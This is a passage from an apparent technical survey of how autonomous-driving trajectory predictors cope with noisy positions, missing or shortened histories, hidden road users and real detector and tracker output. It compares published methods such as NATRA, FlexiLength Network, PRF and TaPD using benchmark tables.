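The other four predictors lost accuracy in the same way. Forecast-MAE was the most sensitive to noise, and across all models errors grew by up to six times. In this small sample, models that ranked lower on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, which uses clean data, tended to be more sensitive, so there was no trade-off between accuracy on clean data and robustness.

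### Training on noisy copies

The simplest remedy changes only the training data. Engineers copy the training scenes, add noise to the histories, keep the recorded futures as targets, and train as before. A network that relies on the last two positions now makes large errors in training, so it learns to combine more of the history. Engineers can also remove samples from the copied histories. *RealTraj* (2024), a method for pedestrians, adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ to simulated tracks and sets missed detections to zero.

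Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE with radio noise that varied randomly between 0.1 and 2 m. Both models' errors then stayed below about 1.2 times the clean error for noise up to 2 m, and below about 1.5 times at 5 m, well beyond the training range.

Hagenus and colleagues warn that training on perturbed data often reduces accuracy on clean data. In the TNO benchmark this loss was usually small, and it has to be weighed against how often the fault occurs. Training on noisy copies of the data adds no computation on the vehicle. A causal predictor meant to withstand noise should therefore be compared with the same network trained on noisy copies, not only with one trained on clean data.

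### Cleaning the history first

Engineers can also put a filter in front of the predictor. An exponential moving average, for example, replaces each position with a mix of the new measurement and the previous average:

$$m_t=a\,\tilde{s}_t+(1-a)\,m_{t-1}.$$

A small $a$ removes more noise but makes the average lag behind. With $a=0.5$ and ten samples a second, the smoothed position of a car moving at 10 m/s trails the true one by 1 m. A wavelet filter splits the track into slow and fast variations and removes the small fast ones. A Kalman filter predicts the next position from a motion model, then corrects it towards the measurement by an amount that depends on the assumed measurement noise.

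Salehi and colleagues put a Kalman filter in front of the original DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE. With 5 m of radio noise, minFDE was about 3.0 m for DeMo++ and 9.8 m for Forecast-MAE, compared with 1.5 m and 1.8 m after retraining. However, they set the filter's assumed position error to 0.3 m and kept this setting when the actual error was many times larger, which makes a filter follow bad measurements too closely. Retraining beat this particular filter, but one that accounted for which positions came by radio might have done much better.

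A neural network can also learn to remove the noise. *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents* (2025) trains a denoiser without clean versions of the tracks. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) adds noise to the learned features that describe each object in an end-to-end driving model, and trains a small network to remove it. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs noisy first-person recordings of pedestrians with clean future paths. Its model, which denoises and forecasts at the same time, reduced errors by 10% to 15% on average. The work is intended for robots moving among people, but its noise comes from real observations.

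All these methods require deciding what counts as noise. Da Silva Martins et al. (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, avoid a final decision by giving the predictor an estimate of each observation's uncertainty. Randomized smoothing instead feeds the predictor several randomly perturbed copies of the history and combines the forecasts. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) found that it reduced errors under deliberate attacks with little or no loss of accuracy on clean data.

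### Learning to discard the noise

NATRA, short for "noise-agnostic framework for trajectory prediction", is a learned denoiser with a more elaborate training objective. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is zero if the two are independent. Let $X$ be the noisy history, $\hat{X}$ the denoiser's output and $Y$ the clean future. Li and colleagues want to minimise

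$$\alpha\, I(X;\hat{X})-I(\hat{X};Y).$$

The first term penalises the output for keeping information about the noisy history. On its own, it would favour a constant output. The second term rewards information that helps predict the future, so ideally the denoiser keeps the car's real motion and drops the random jitter. Neither term can be calculated directly, so training uses an upper bound for the first and a lower bound for the second, each estimated with a neural network.

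Two more losses help train the denoiser. The reconstruction loss trains it to fill in hidden positions, with the noisy positions as targets because the method assumes no clean history. This still works if the noise is independent, since the hidden error cannot be predicted from the other positions and the best guess is close to the true path. The ranking loss, $\max(0,\,d_{\text{denoised}}-d_{\text{noisy}}+\Delta)$, compares the best forecast from the denoised history with the best from the noisy one. It is positive unless the denoised forecast is closer to the truth by at least a margin $\Delta$. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three losses and the ordinary prediction error. Only the denoiser and the predictor run on the road.

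Li and colleagues tested the method on ETH/UCY (1,536 pedestrians in five scenes), the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD, 5,232 tracks from a university campus) and Argoverse (324,557 driving scenes). They combined it with three existing predictors, GraphTern, EqMotion and HiVT. They trained and tested every method in the table, including the plain predictors, on noisy histories. The values are average errors for the best of 20 predicted paths on ETH/UCY and SDD, and the best of six on Argoverse.

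| Test | Predictor alone | With moving average | With wavelet filter | With NATRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY, $\sigma=0.2$, GraphTern | 0.39 m | 0.36 m | 0.34 m | 0.31 m |
| ETH/UCY, $\sigma=0.4$, GraphTern | 0.51 m | 0.47 m | 0.44 m | 0.40 m |
| SDD, $\sigma=0.4$, EqMotion | 13.46 px | 12.79 px | 12.38 px | 11.92 px |
| Argoverse, $\sigma=4$, HiVT | 0.93 m | 0.91 m | 0.90 m | 0.87 m |

NATRA also had the lowest error with Poisson noise, with a mix of Poisson and Gaussian noise, and with random scaling of the positions. On Argoverse, the only driving dataset, its advantage is small, at 6% over HiVT alone and 3% over the wavelet filter. With a single path instead of six, the advantage over HiVT alone is 12%. The tables do not give the spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are. They also leave out the errors without added noise,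 which are needed to calculate relative degradation.

Salehi and colleagues suggest that predictors trained on noisy data may not need special denoising modules. Li and colleagues' results suggest that denoising can still help, since it reduced the errors of plain predictors that had already been trained on noisy data.

Most of NATRA's benefit came from its reconstruction and ranking losses, which are more conventional than the mutual-information terms that motivate the method. When Li and colleagues added the parts one by one to GraphTern on ETH/UCY, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.48 m with the term that rewards information about the future, and to 0.47 m with the penalty on information about the noisy history. The reconstruction loss then reduced it to 0.42 m, and the ranking loss to 0.40 m.

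NATRA was also tested without artificial noise, on the 10% of recorded histories in ETH/UCY that were least well fitted by a smooth cubic curve. It reduced GraphTern's error on these histories from 0.48 to 0.42 m. However, a cubic also fits badly when a pedestrian suddenly turns or stops, so the selection probably mixes measurement errors with unusual movement.

None of the comparisons includes a causal method. NATRA learns only from statistical dependence, without a causal model, so its results provide a baseline for causal predictors but do not show whether they can outperform it.

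### Errors that last longer than one sample

Independent noise is easy to generate but differs from real sensor errors. A distant car covers fewer camera pixels and returns fewer lidar points, as *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out, and errors change over time with light and shadow. *PEM* (2023) adds occlusion and the object's properties to the factors that affect errors. According to *EMPERROR* (2024), detection errors can also be correlated among groups of objects. If the detector shifts a whole row of cars by the same 0.2 m, the gaps between them remain correct, whereas independent noise changes every gap.

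The correlation of errors over time matters most for prediction. If errors of 0.2 m at ten samples a second each have a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, the track looks smoother than with independent errors, and the speed error between successive samples drops from 2.8 to 1.3 m/s. But the speed error of a straight-line fit through 11 samples rises from 0.19 to 0.29 m/s, because the errors no longer cancel as well. The usual test with independent errors can therefore make noise look too harmful for predictors that use successive differences and too harmless for those that average.

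Persistent errors are also harder to detect. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) checked whether an object's movement was physically plausible. In one test, the check caught over 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 m, but it was less effective when errors lasted several frames.

Experimenters can generate more realistic noise with models that learn from real sensor data how each error depends on the previous one. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews such models. Experimenters can also run a real detector and tracker instead of choosing a noise model.

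The noise that Salehi and colleagues use grows with distance and is larger for hidden road users, but it has no lasting offset. This assumption is optimistic, particularly for the radio reports. A car that places itself 5 m too far to the left will probably still do so a tenth of a second later, and everything it reports will be off by the same amount. Averaging 50 independent errors of 5 m, one for each sample in an Argoverse 2 history, reduces the error to about 0.7 m in each direction, but it does not reduce a 5 m offset shared by all 50 samples.

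## Missing frames, short histories and hidden road users

Noise changes the measurements in a history, but on the road some frames have no measurement, and the effect depends on which frames these are. Suppose a predictor expects two seconds of history, or 20 frames, for the oncoming car at the crosswalk. The detector may miss the car in a few scattered frames. A passing van may hide it for a second in the middle of the history. The car may have come into range only half a second ago, so it has only five frames. A pedestrian behind a parked van may not appear in any frame.

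The tracker also affects whether the predictor receives a track with a gap or a short history. *A Two-Block RNN-based Trajectory Prediction from Incomplete Trajectory* (2022) deals with road users that the detector temporarily misses partway through a track. If the tracker treats a reappearing car as a new one, it discards the older frames, leaving a short history instead of a gap. In *Recover to Predict*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2026) name this as a common cause of short histories, along with cars having just come into range.

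Deleting frames at random reproduces only the scattered losses. Of the 125,970 ways to delete 8 of 20 frames, only 13 remove one unbroken block, and only one of those removes the oldest eight. Nearly every test history therefore still covers most of the two seconds, with observed frames on both sides of most gaps.

Such gaps are easy to fill. If the car brakes steadily at 3 m/s² and one frame is missing, a straight line between the two neighbouring frames gives a position off by 1.5 cm. If the two nearest observations are a full second apart, the error in the middle is 38 cm. While the car is still behind the van, there is no later observation to draw the line to. Randomly deleting some frames also cannot test the case of a pedestrian the sensors never detected.

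### How a gap enters the predictor

A predictor's input array has a fixed size, so the software has to fill a missing frame's cell with some value. In the following example, a car is driving at a steady 10 m/s, and the detector missed it 0.3 seconds ago. Positions are in metres along the lane, measured from the car's current position.

| What the software enters | −0.4 s | −0.3 s | −0.2 s | −0.1 s | Now | Speed from frame to frame (m/s) |
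|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Zero | −4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 40, −20, 10, 10 |
| Last known value | −4 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0, 20, 10, 10 |
| Interpolated value | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Zero and a validity flag | −4 | skip | −2 | −1 | 0 | 10 (over 0.2 s), 10, 10 |

With a plain zero, the car seems to jump 4 m forward and then 2 m back. The flag lets the predictor ignore the cell and compute the speed from the frames on either side. The car moves 2 m in the 0.2 seconds between them, which gives the correct 10 m/s.

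This works only if the network uses the flag. A transformer can leave flagged frames out of its calculations. If the flag is another input number, the network has to learn its meaning from training scenes with gaps. Without a flag, a network can still learn to recognise zeros as gaps if it is trained on gaps filled with zeros, as in RealTraj, but it may then confuse a gap with a car at the origin.

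Interpolation gives the right answer here because the speed is constant. For a longer gap, it produces a smooth path that looks like a measurement, so the software should mark it as an estimate. Repeating the last known position is riskier because a moving car that disappears behind a van will look parked until it reappears.

### Histories shorter than in training

Xu and Fu (2024), in *Adapting to Length Shift*, tested how a predictor trained on one length of history performs when given a shorter one. They used AgentFormer, a transformer, on nuScenes, a driving dataset with two samples a second. The average error of the best of five predicted paths was 1.86 m with the usual four frames of history, 2.00 m with three and 2.26 m with two.

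They then trained a separate model on two-frame histories, and its error was 2.02 m. So 0.24 m of the 0.40 m increase came from the mismatch between training and test, and the remaining 0.16 m came from the missing frames.

Xu and Fu traced the mismatch to two parts of the transformer. The first numbers the frames, so the current frame is number 4 in a four-frame history but number 2 in a two-frame history. In training, number 2 meant the frame one second before the current one. The second part, layer normalisation, rescales the network's internal values with factors that fit four-frame histories, but shorter histories produce values with a different mean and spread.

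Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test on Argoverse 2, keeping only the latest one to four seconds of the five-second history. They used DeMo, the transformer-based predictor whose robust variant Salehi and colleagues tested under noise. The table gives minADE in metres for six predicted paths over six seconds. Its last three rows show remedies that the following sections explain: FLN from Xu and Fu, PRF from Zhou and colleagues, and the method in *TaPD* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

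| Predictor | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo, trained on 5 s only | 0.861 | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.662 | 0.658 |
| A separate DeMo for each length | 0.675 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.659 | 0.658 |
| DeMo with FLN | 0.651 | 0.644 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.621 |
| DeMo with TaPD | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| DeMo with PRF | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.596 |

With one second of history instead of five, the original DeMo's error rises by 31%. Training a separate model for each history length removes 92% of this increase, although Zhou and colleagues call the gains from separate models modest. The four older seconds therefore add little to what the map, the neighbours and the latest second already provide. With half a second of history on the older Argoverse 1 dataset, separate training removes only 64% of the increase, so a larger share of the loss there comes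 from missing information.

The test is milder than a real late detection in two respects. The remaining frames keep their recorded headings and speeds, whereas a tracker that has just detected a car has had little time to estimate them. The remaining frames also always include the current one. However, the test shortens every road user's history at once, while in traffic the neighbours of a newly detected car may have complete histories.

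With a single frame, accuracy falls much further. *Improving Partially Observed Trajectories Forecasting by Target-driven Self-Distillation* (Shu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested HiVT on Argoverse 1, where a full history has 20 frames. HiVT's minADE was 0.661 m with the full history, 0.742 m with five frames and 1.056 m with one. The paper's own method, designed for incomplete histories, still had an error of 1.002 m with one frame. In the TNO benchmark, retraining also hardly helped MultiPath++ with a single sample. *ITPNet* (2024) addresses the slightly easier problem of predicting from two positions, which give the car's speed and direction.

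### Interrupted histories

Shu and colleagues also deleted frames at random. Deleting 40% of the frames this way raised HiVT's error from 0.661 to 0.783 m, while removing the oldest half of the history raised it only to 0.693 m, even though that left fewer frames covering a shorter period.

The difference is even larger on Argoverse 2. Randomly deleting 20% of the frames raised DeMo's error from 0.680 to 1.199 m, a larger increase than Zhou and colleagues found when they removed the oldest four seconds. This is probably because the network had not been trained on histories with gaps. Missing information cannot explain the increase, since most gaps at that deletion rate are only one frame long. If the current frame is also deleted, the forecast starts from an outdated position as well.

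This experiment does not include a simple comparison with interpolation, which should restore most single missing frames to within a few centimetres. Interpolation might have removed much of the loss in accuracy without any change to the network, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate methods would improve on it.

Pretraining a model to reconstruct missing data did not guarantee robustness either. Forecast-MAE learns to reconstruct masked parts of tracks before it learns to predict, yet its error rose from 0.712 to 2.703 m with 40% of the frames missing. At the same rate, Shu and colleagues' method reduced DeMo's error from 1.976 to 1.143 m. Oddly, the error with their method was lower with 80% of the frames missing (1.172 m) than with 60% (1.423 m). Their significance tests compare deletion rates, not repeated training runs, so the tests don't measure how much these errors vary by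 chance.

None of these experiments leaves one long gap in the middle of an otherwise complete history. Continuous masking in Shu and colleagues' tests starts at the oldest frame, so it produces a short history. A predictor that does well in both of their tests could still fail when a car reappears from behind a van and the tracker correctly links it to its old track. The distinction also matters for causal predictors, because Wang and colleagues test theirs on deleted frames.

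### Training on shortened histories

The most direct remedy is to train the model on histories of different lengths. Engineers follow the same procedure as for training on noisy copies, but remove the oldest frames instead of adding noise.

Simply mixing history lengths in training can reduce accuracy on complete histories. When Xu and Fu trained AgentFormer on a mix of the three lengths, its error with two frames fell from 2.26 to 2.14 m, but its error with all four rose from 1.86 to 1.94 m. When they used short histories more often, the two-frame error fell further, to 2.10 m, and the four-frame error rose to 2.05 m. An earlier study, *How many Observations are Enough?* (2022), found no benefit from training one model on variable lengths, and suggested that such a model learns average features that are not the best for any length.

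Xu and Fu's FlexiLength Network (FLN) avoids most of this conflict. It shares almost all weights across history lengths but gives each length its own frame numbering and normalisation. It is also trained to make its forecasts from short histories resemble those from the full history. Its errors on nuScenes were 1.92 m with two frames and 1.83 m with four, so it lost no accuracy on complete histories. Training takes longer because each step processes several versions of the scene. The results on Argoverse 1 are harder to interpret because the tables list histories of up to 30 frames, while the paper describes 20 observed frames.

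Training has to include short histories. Fan and colleagues trained their method only on histories of three to five seconds and tested it on one-second histories. The error was 0.671 m, barely lower than the 0.675 m of a separate model without their method. Training on all five history lengths reduced the error to 0.617 m.

Zhou and colleagues use shortened histories to get more training examples from each recording. An Argoverse 2 scene has 110 frames, the first 50 for history and the other 60 for the future. They also end the history at frame 40, 30 or 20 and predict the next 60 frames, so one recording provides four prediction tasks. This reduced minADE by 0.035 m with one second of history and by 0.039 m with five. Since the gain was no larger for short histories, it probably comes from more training examples rather than better handling of missing data.

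### Learning from the complete history

Distillation trains a student network that sees part of the history to imitate a teacher network that sees all of it. Engineers usually train the teacher first, on complete histories. They then give the teacher the full history of a scene and the student a shortened one. The student's training loss combines its forecast error with the difference between its internal features and the teacher's. After training, the vehicle uses only the student to make forecasts on the road.

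Like mixed training, this can make the student less accurate on complete histories. In the comparison by Shu and colleagues, an existing method named POP raised HiVT's error on complete histories from 0.661 to 0.672 m. On nuScenes, it raised the complete-history error of another predictor, LAformer, from 1.197 to 1.235 m. Training also takes longer, 64 hours instead of 32 for HiVT.

Shu and colleagues shorten the procedure by using one network as both teacher and student. In every training step, the network learns to forecast from both the complete history and a randomly masked copy, and to make the average features of the two more similar. Training HiVT this way takes 35 hours. The error on complete histories fell slightly, to 0.653 m, but the method also adds a module that predicts intermediate target points, which may have contributed.

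Their ablation adds the parts one at a time. For a smaller HiVT with five frames of history, training on masked copies reduced the error from 0.754 to 0.740 m, and imitation through feature matching reduced it by only another 0.001 m. The imitation helped more with a single frame, where it lowered the error from 1.089 to 1.040 m.

The Progressive Retrospective Framework (PRF) from Zhou and colleagues divides the imitation into small steps. One unit turns the features of a one-second history into those of a two-second history, the next turns these into three-second features, and so on up to five. Each unit computes

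$$\tilde F^{\,v-1}=g\odot F^{\,v}+r ,$$

where $F^{v}$ are the features of the shorter history and $\tilde F^{\,v-1}$ the estimate for the next longer one. The gate $g$, with values between 0 and 1, decides how much of each feature to keep, and $r$ is a learned correction for the missing second. With one second of history, going step by step gave an error of 0.652 m, compared with 0.663 m for a direct jump to five seconds. With the full history, both versions had an error of 0.635 m. The additional training examples described above account for the rest of the way to the 0.617 and 0.596 m in the table.

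PRF improves accuracy on complete histories but slows forecasts from short ones. On a fast graphics card, a forecast took 0.140 seconds with the full history and 0.268 seconds with one second of it. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers almost 2 m in the added time, though Zhou and colleagues consider the overhead modest. The delay is longest for road users who have just appeared, some of whom may be close. Zhou and colleagues also show failures with one-second histories in U-turns, compound turns and merging from a ramp.

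Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Observation Length of Trajectory Prediction via Contrastive Learning*, use contrastive training to learn features that stay the same across history lengths. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, DeMo with this training had an error of 0.641 m with one second of history and 0.615 m with five. These "length-invariant" features are not necessarily causal, because a spurious correlation can be present in both one-second and five-second histories.

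### Reconstructing the missing part

Engineers can fill in the missing frames before prediction (imputation) instead of adapting the predictor to short histories. Fan and colleagues do this in three stages. They first train a predictor on real histories of all lengths, with distillation between neighbouring lengths. They then train a second network to infer the missing older frames from the visible ones, the map and the other road users. Finally, they freeze the second network and continue training the predictor on the completed histories.

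The reconstruction is fairly accurate by the reported measure, which is the average distance between the true past and the best of six reconstructed pasts. This distance is 0.38 m when four of the five seconds are missing and 0.10 m when one second is missing. On the road, however, the vehicle would not know which of the six is the best.

The reconstructed histories improve the forecast only a little. With one second of history, sharing weights between the lengths gave an error of 0.650 m, distillation reduced it to 0.621 m, and reconstruction to 0.617 m. With the full history, the complete method had an error of 0.599 m, compared with 0.658 m for the original DeMo. But the vehicle has to run a second network whenever frames are missing.

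The benefit should be small, because the reconstruction network receives the same frames, map and neighbours as the predictor and so cannot add information about this particular car. It can only convert that information into the form the predictor was trained on. PRF also learns to reconstruct the past, but only as an extra training task, and does not run that part on the road.

The results of PRF and TaPD are very similar, but they don't confirm each other independently. The papers share three authors and give identical figures for the competing methods.

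A reconstructed past may be wrong, and the predictor should allow for this. *Diffusion^2* (2025) infers a pedestrian's earlier path from two frames and accounts for the uncertainty of that inference in its forecast. *LoRFT* (2026) reviews other work in which a single model both fills in gaps and forecasts.

The system can also keep more information about road users it observed earlier. *SHARP* (2026) processes short windows of data one after another and carries information about each road user from window to window. This could help with a car that disappears behind a van, if the tracker recognises it when it reappears, but it cannot help with a car that has just come into range.

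### Road users out of sight

A predictor that only extends existing tracks cannot predict the motion of a pedestrian the sensors have never detected. Ordinary benchmarks hardly test for this.

The true positions of hidden road users are hard to establish. *BeyondSight* (2026) adds positions to nuScenes for periods when a road user was completely hidden. If the road user reappeared, the method fits a smooth path between the two sightings. Otherwise, it uses the output of a trained motion predictor. A new predictor's score against these labels therefore partly reflects how well it agrees with that predictor.

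Early systems assumed the worst about road users they had never seen. *Don't double it* (2026) describes the extreme version, in which an infinitely long vehicle comes out of the hidden area at maximum speed. Researchers express the assumption as a reachable set, which contains every place a hidden road user could reach within a given time. If a car just out of view can drive at up to 14 m/s, its reachable set for the next three seconds covers 42 m of its lane. Planning around the whole set is safe but can bring the autonomous vehicle to a standstill in dense traffic. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) therefore uses recorded traffic to learn how risky each area is.

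Other methods estimate whether hidden areas contain road users. *Scene Informer* (2023) places candidate points in these areas, estimates whether a road user occupies each one, and predicts a path. Overall accuracy can be misleading because most hidden places are empty, so a model that always predicted "empty" would usually be right. *Scene Informer* reports accuracy separately for occupied and free points, and *Don't double it* uses a correlation measure that accounts for the imbalance.

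The behaviour of visible drivers can also help reveal hidden road users. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) divides the surroundings into cells and gives each hidden cell a 0.5 probability of being occupied, then revises these probabilities based on how nearby human drivers behave. If a car in the next lane stops at an empty-looking crosswalk, there may be a pedestrian in front of it.

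This inference relies on a correlation between the two cars' behaviour. The pedestrian causes the neighbouring car to stop and will soon cause the oncoming car to stop too, even if neither car influences the other. A predictor that ignored the neighbouring car because it has no causal effect on the oncoming car would lose the only sign of the pedestrian.

The planner can also allow for hidden road users without knowing whether they exist. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) plans the vehicle's speed from a likely forecast, but uses reachable sets to make sure a safe fallback remains. For example, a pedestrian could step out from behind a van 10 m ahead. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop in time only from a speed below about 8.8 m/s (20 mph).

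## Predictions made from real detectors and trackers

Most experiments on noise and missing frames started from clean recordings and added one fault at a time. In a vehicle, the history comes from a detector and a tracker, whose faults tend to occur together. If a van briefly hides the oncoming car at the crosswalk, the detector loses the car, and the tracker extrapolates its path for a few frames and then ends the track. When the car reappears, the tracker may start a new track for it or make an identity switch. If only part of the car is visible, the detector may also get its heading wrong or report a false object next to the van.

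According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), predictors trained on curated histories, which people or offline software have cleaned up, often struggle with the output of real detectors and trackers. Tests on curated histories also leave out cases where the detector would miss a road user or report one that isn't there.

### Matching tracks to road users

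In a curated dataset, each history belongs to a known road user, so a prediction can be compared with that road user's recorded future. A tracker labels its tracks with arbitrary numbers, so the experimenter must match each track to a road user before measuring error, as *Inverting the Pose Forecasting Pipeline with SPF2* (2020) pointed out.

*Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) matches tracks to real road users in nuScenes by their positions at the current moment. The Hungarian algorithm pairs them one to one so that the total distance between paired positions is as small as possible. A pair counts only if the two positions are within 2 m. The paper then compares the forecast for each matched track with the road user's true future.

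If the detector places one car 0.6 m from its true position and another 2.5 m off, only the first car's track is matched. The second car counts as a missed road user, and its track counts as a false one.

minADE and minFDE don't count either of these errors, because they average over matched pairs only. A detector can therefore improve both measures by missing road users whose motion is hard to predict. Suppose a predictor has an error of 1 m for each of eight road users and 6 m for each of two distant ones, giving an average of 2 m. With a worse detector that misses the two distant ones, the average falls to 1 m. Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, showed that simple baselines could exploit weaknesses in the standard measures.

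They proposed scoring detection and forecasting together, and Xu and colleagues adopted one of their scores, the mean forecasting average precision (mAPf), which runs from 0 to 1. A forecast counts as correct only if the current position is within 2 m of a true road user and the best predicted end point is within 4 m of the true one. Precision is the share of forecasts that are correct, and recall is the share of true road users with a correct forecast. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, so missing real road users and detecting ones that do not exist both lower it. Like the miss rate, mAPf does not change when an error grows or shrinks without crossing a cut-off.

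Another option is to control the detector's recall. *Inverting the Pose Forecasting Pipeline with SPF2* averages displacement errors over several recall levels. *MC-DeTra* (Diuzhev and Yudin, 2026) evaluates forecasts at the setting where the detector finds 80% of the vehicles. But two detectors with the same recall may find different vehicles, and other papers use other recall levels, object classes and datasets. Diuzhev and Yudin therefore consider a fair comparison with published results infeasible and compare only variants of their own system.

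### Conventional predictors on real tracks

Xu and colleagues gave two conventional predictors, AgentFormer and LaPred, either true tracks or tracks from ViP3D and UniAD, which are camera-based networks that detect, track and forecast within one model. AgentFormer and LaPred had been trained only on curated data. All the models in the table output five paths.

| Source of tracks | Predictor | mAPf | minADE | Miss rate |
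|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tracks | AgentFormer | 0.388 | 1.85 m | 31.5% |
| True tracks | LaPred | 0.588 | 1.55 m | 20.8% |
| ViP3D | AgentFormer | 0.056 | 2.42 m | 35.3% |
| ViP3D | LaPred | 0.092 | 2.61 m | 28.2% |
| ViP3D | ViP3D itself | 0.021 | 4.02 m | 50.5% |
| UniAD | AgentFormer | 0.069 | 2.53 m | 38.4% |
| UniAD | LaPred | 0.123 | 2.68 m | 27.8% |
| UniAD | UniAD itself | 0.094 | 2.07 m | 28.3% |

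With UniAD's tracks, LaPred's minADE was 73% higher than with true tracks, and its mAPf was 79% lower. The rise in minADE understates the problem because it leaves out the vehicles that UniAD did not find.

LaPred beats AgentFormer on all three measures with true tracks. With tracks from real detectors and trackers, LaPred still has the higher mAPf and the lower miss rate, but AgentFormer has the lower minADE. LaPred's errors are probably larger when it does miss.

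Xu and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end models forecast no better than conventional predictors given the same tracks. Their results clearly support this for ViP3D. The results for UniAD are mixed, since it does worse than LaPred on mAPf, their main measure, but much better on minADE.

In another test, a tracker received the true position of every vehicle, so only the links between frames could be wrong. It made 165 identity switches in about 10,300 positions, a total calculated from the published tracking scores. LaPred's minADE rose from 1.21 to 1.35 m (12%), and its mAPf fell from 0.757 to 0.730. LaPred's scores on true tracks differ from those in the table, so only the changes within this test are comparable. Since switches affected under 2% of positions, each one probably worsened the predictions considerably.

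Missing vehicles had a much larger effect on mAPf. MUTR3D, a camera-based detector and tracker, made only 11 identity switches but missed about 65% of the positions, and the positions it found were off by 0.55 m on average. LaPred's mAPf was 0.198 with these tracks. A better predictor cannot recover much of this loss if most vehicles are missing from its input.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the stored map. AgentFormer's mAPf fell from 0.388 to 0.057 with an empty map and to 0.034 with a map that another network had inferred from camera images. After further training with each type of map, the score was 0.289 with the empty map and 0.361 with the inferred one. The inferred map therefore contained useful information, but the predictor needed further training to use it.

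### Training on tracker output

Further training on real tracks did not easily close the gap in the nuScenes study. A year later, several of the same researchers had more success on Argoverse 2 with *Valeo4Cast* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2024). They ran a lidar detector and a tracker on the training recordings and matched each track to the true road user with the most similar past. They then trained MTR, a conventional predictor, to forecast that road user's recorded future.

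Further training on real tracks raised MTR's mAPf from 43.3 to 63.0 out of 100 and reduced its average displacement error from 1.97 to 0.60 m. Part of the gain may come from learning a different mix of motion rather than from learning to handle faulty tracks, because most objects in this test are stationary and MTR had learned mainly from moving ones. Pretraining on more than 1,300 hours of curated vehicle tracks added only 0.1 points once the model had trained on real tracks.

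The system won the 2024 Argoverse 2 forecasting challenge with 63.8 points, although the runner-up, with 50.5, had better detection and tracking scores. Better tracks evidently do not guarantee better forecasts, but the two entries differ in too many ways to tell why the winner forecast better.

### Passing on the tracker's uncertainty

A tracker usually outputs one position per frame, even if two detections fitted the track almost equally well. Da Silva Martins et al. pass this uncertainty to the predictor by describing each past position as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a covariance.

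For each track, every detection $k$ in the current frame is a candidate with position $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The tracker's matching cost $c_k$ is low if the detection fits the track well. The method turns these costs into weights $w_k$ that are proportional to $e^{-c_k}$ and add up to 1, and then computes

$$\mu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k,\qquad \Sigma=\sum_k w_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}.$$

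The first sum in $\Sigma$ is the uncertainty about where each detected person is. The second is the uncertainty about which detection belongs to the track. This second sum is zero when there is only one candidate and grows as the plausible candidates get farther apart.

Suppose two detections are 2 m apart along a pavement, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Their weighted mean lies 0.4 m from the more likely detection. The variance is 0.25 m² from the error in each position plus 0.64 m² from uncertainty over which detection is right, which gives a standard deviation of 0.94 m. The larger standard deviation indicates that the position is unreliable, but the mean lies between two people, at a point where there may be nobody.

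In each detection's covariance, the standard deviation in each image direction is roughly the size of the box divided by the square root of the detector's confidence score. Even a detection with a confidence of 1 therefore gets a standard deviation about as large as the person's box. Da Silva Martins et al. present this as a rough indication of reliability and do not claim that it is calibrated.

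The predictor receives five numbers for each past position: two coordinates, two standard deviations and a correlation. This requires a new input layer but leaves the core of the network unchanged. A new output layer produces the same five numbers for each future position, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood.

For training, Da Silva Martins et al. add noise to clean histories. The error $n_t$ at one step carries over to the next:

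$$n_{t+1}=(1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t .$$

Here $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ is drawn from the errors of a real tracker. With the default $\theta=0.15$ and a time step $\Delta t$ of 1, 85% of each error carries over to the next step. In the full method, the network is also trained to match the average forecast of a teacher model given the clean history. It isn't trained to match the teacher's uncertainty, because its input is less reliable and its forecasts should be less certain.

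The study tested three predictors on pedestrians in two sets of surveillance video, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT, using tracks from the BoT-SORT tracker. It trained them on the first 80% of each video and tested them on the rest. The table gives minADE, the average displacement error of the best of 20 predicted paths, in metres.

| Dataset and predictor | Clean training | Clean training, Kalman filter | Training on tracker output | Training with correlated noise | Noise and teacher |
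|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, VISTA | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Oxford, MART | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Oxford, SingularTrajectory | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| VIRAT, VISTA | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
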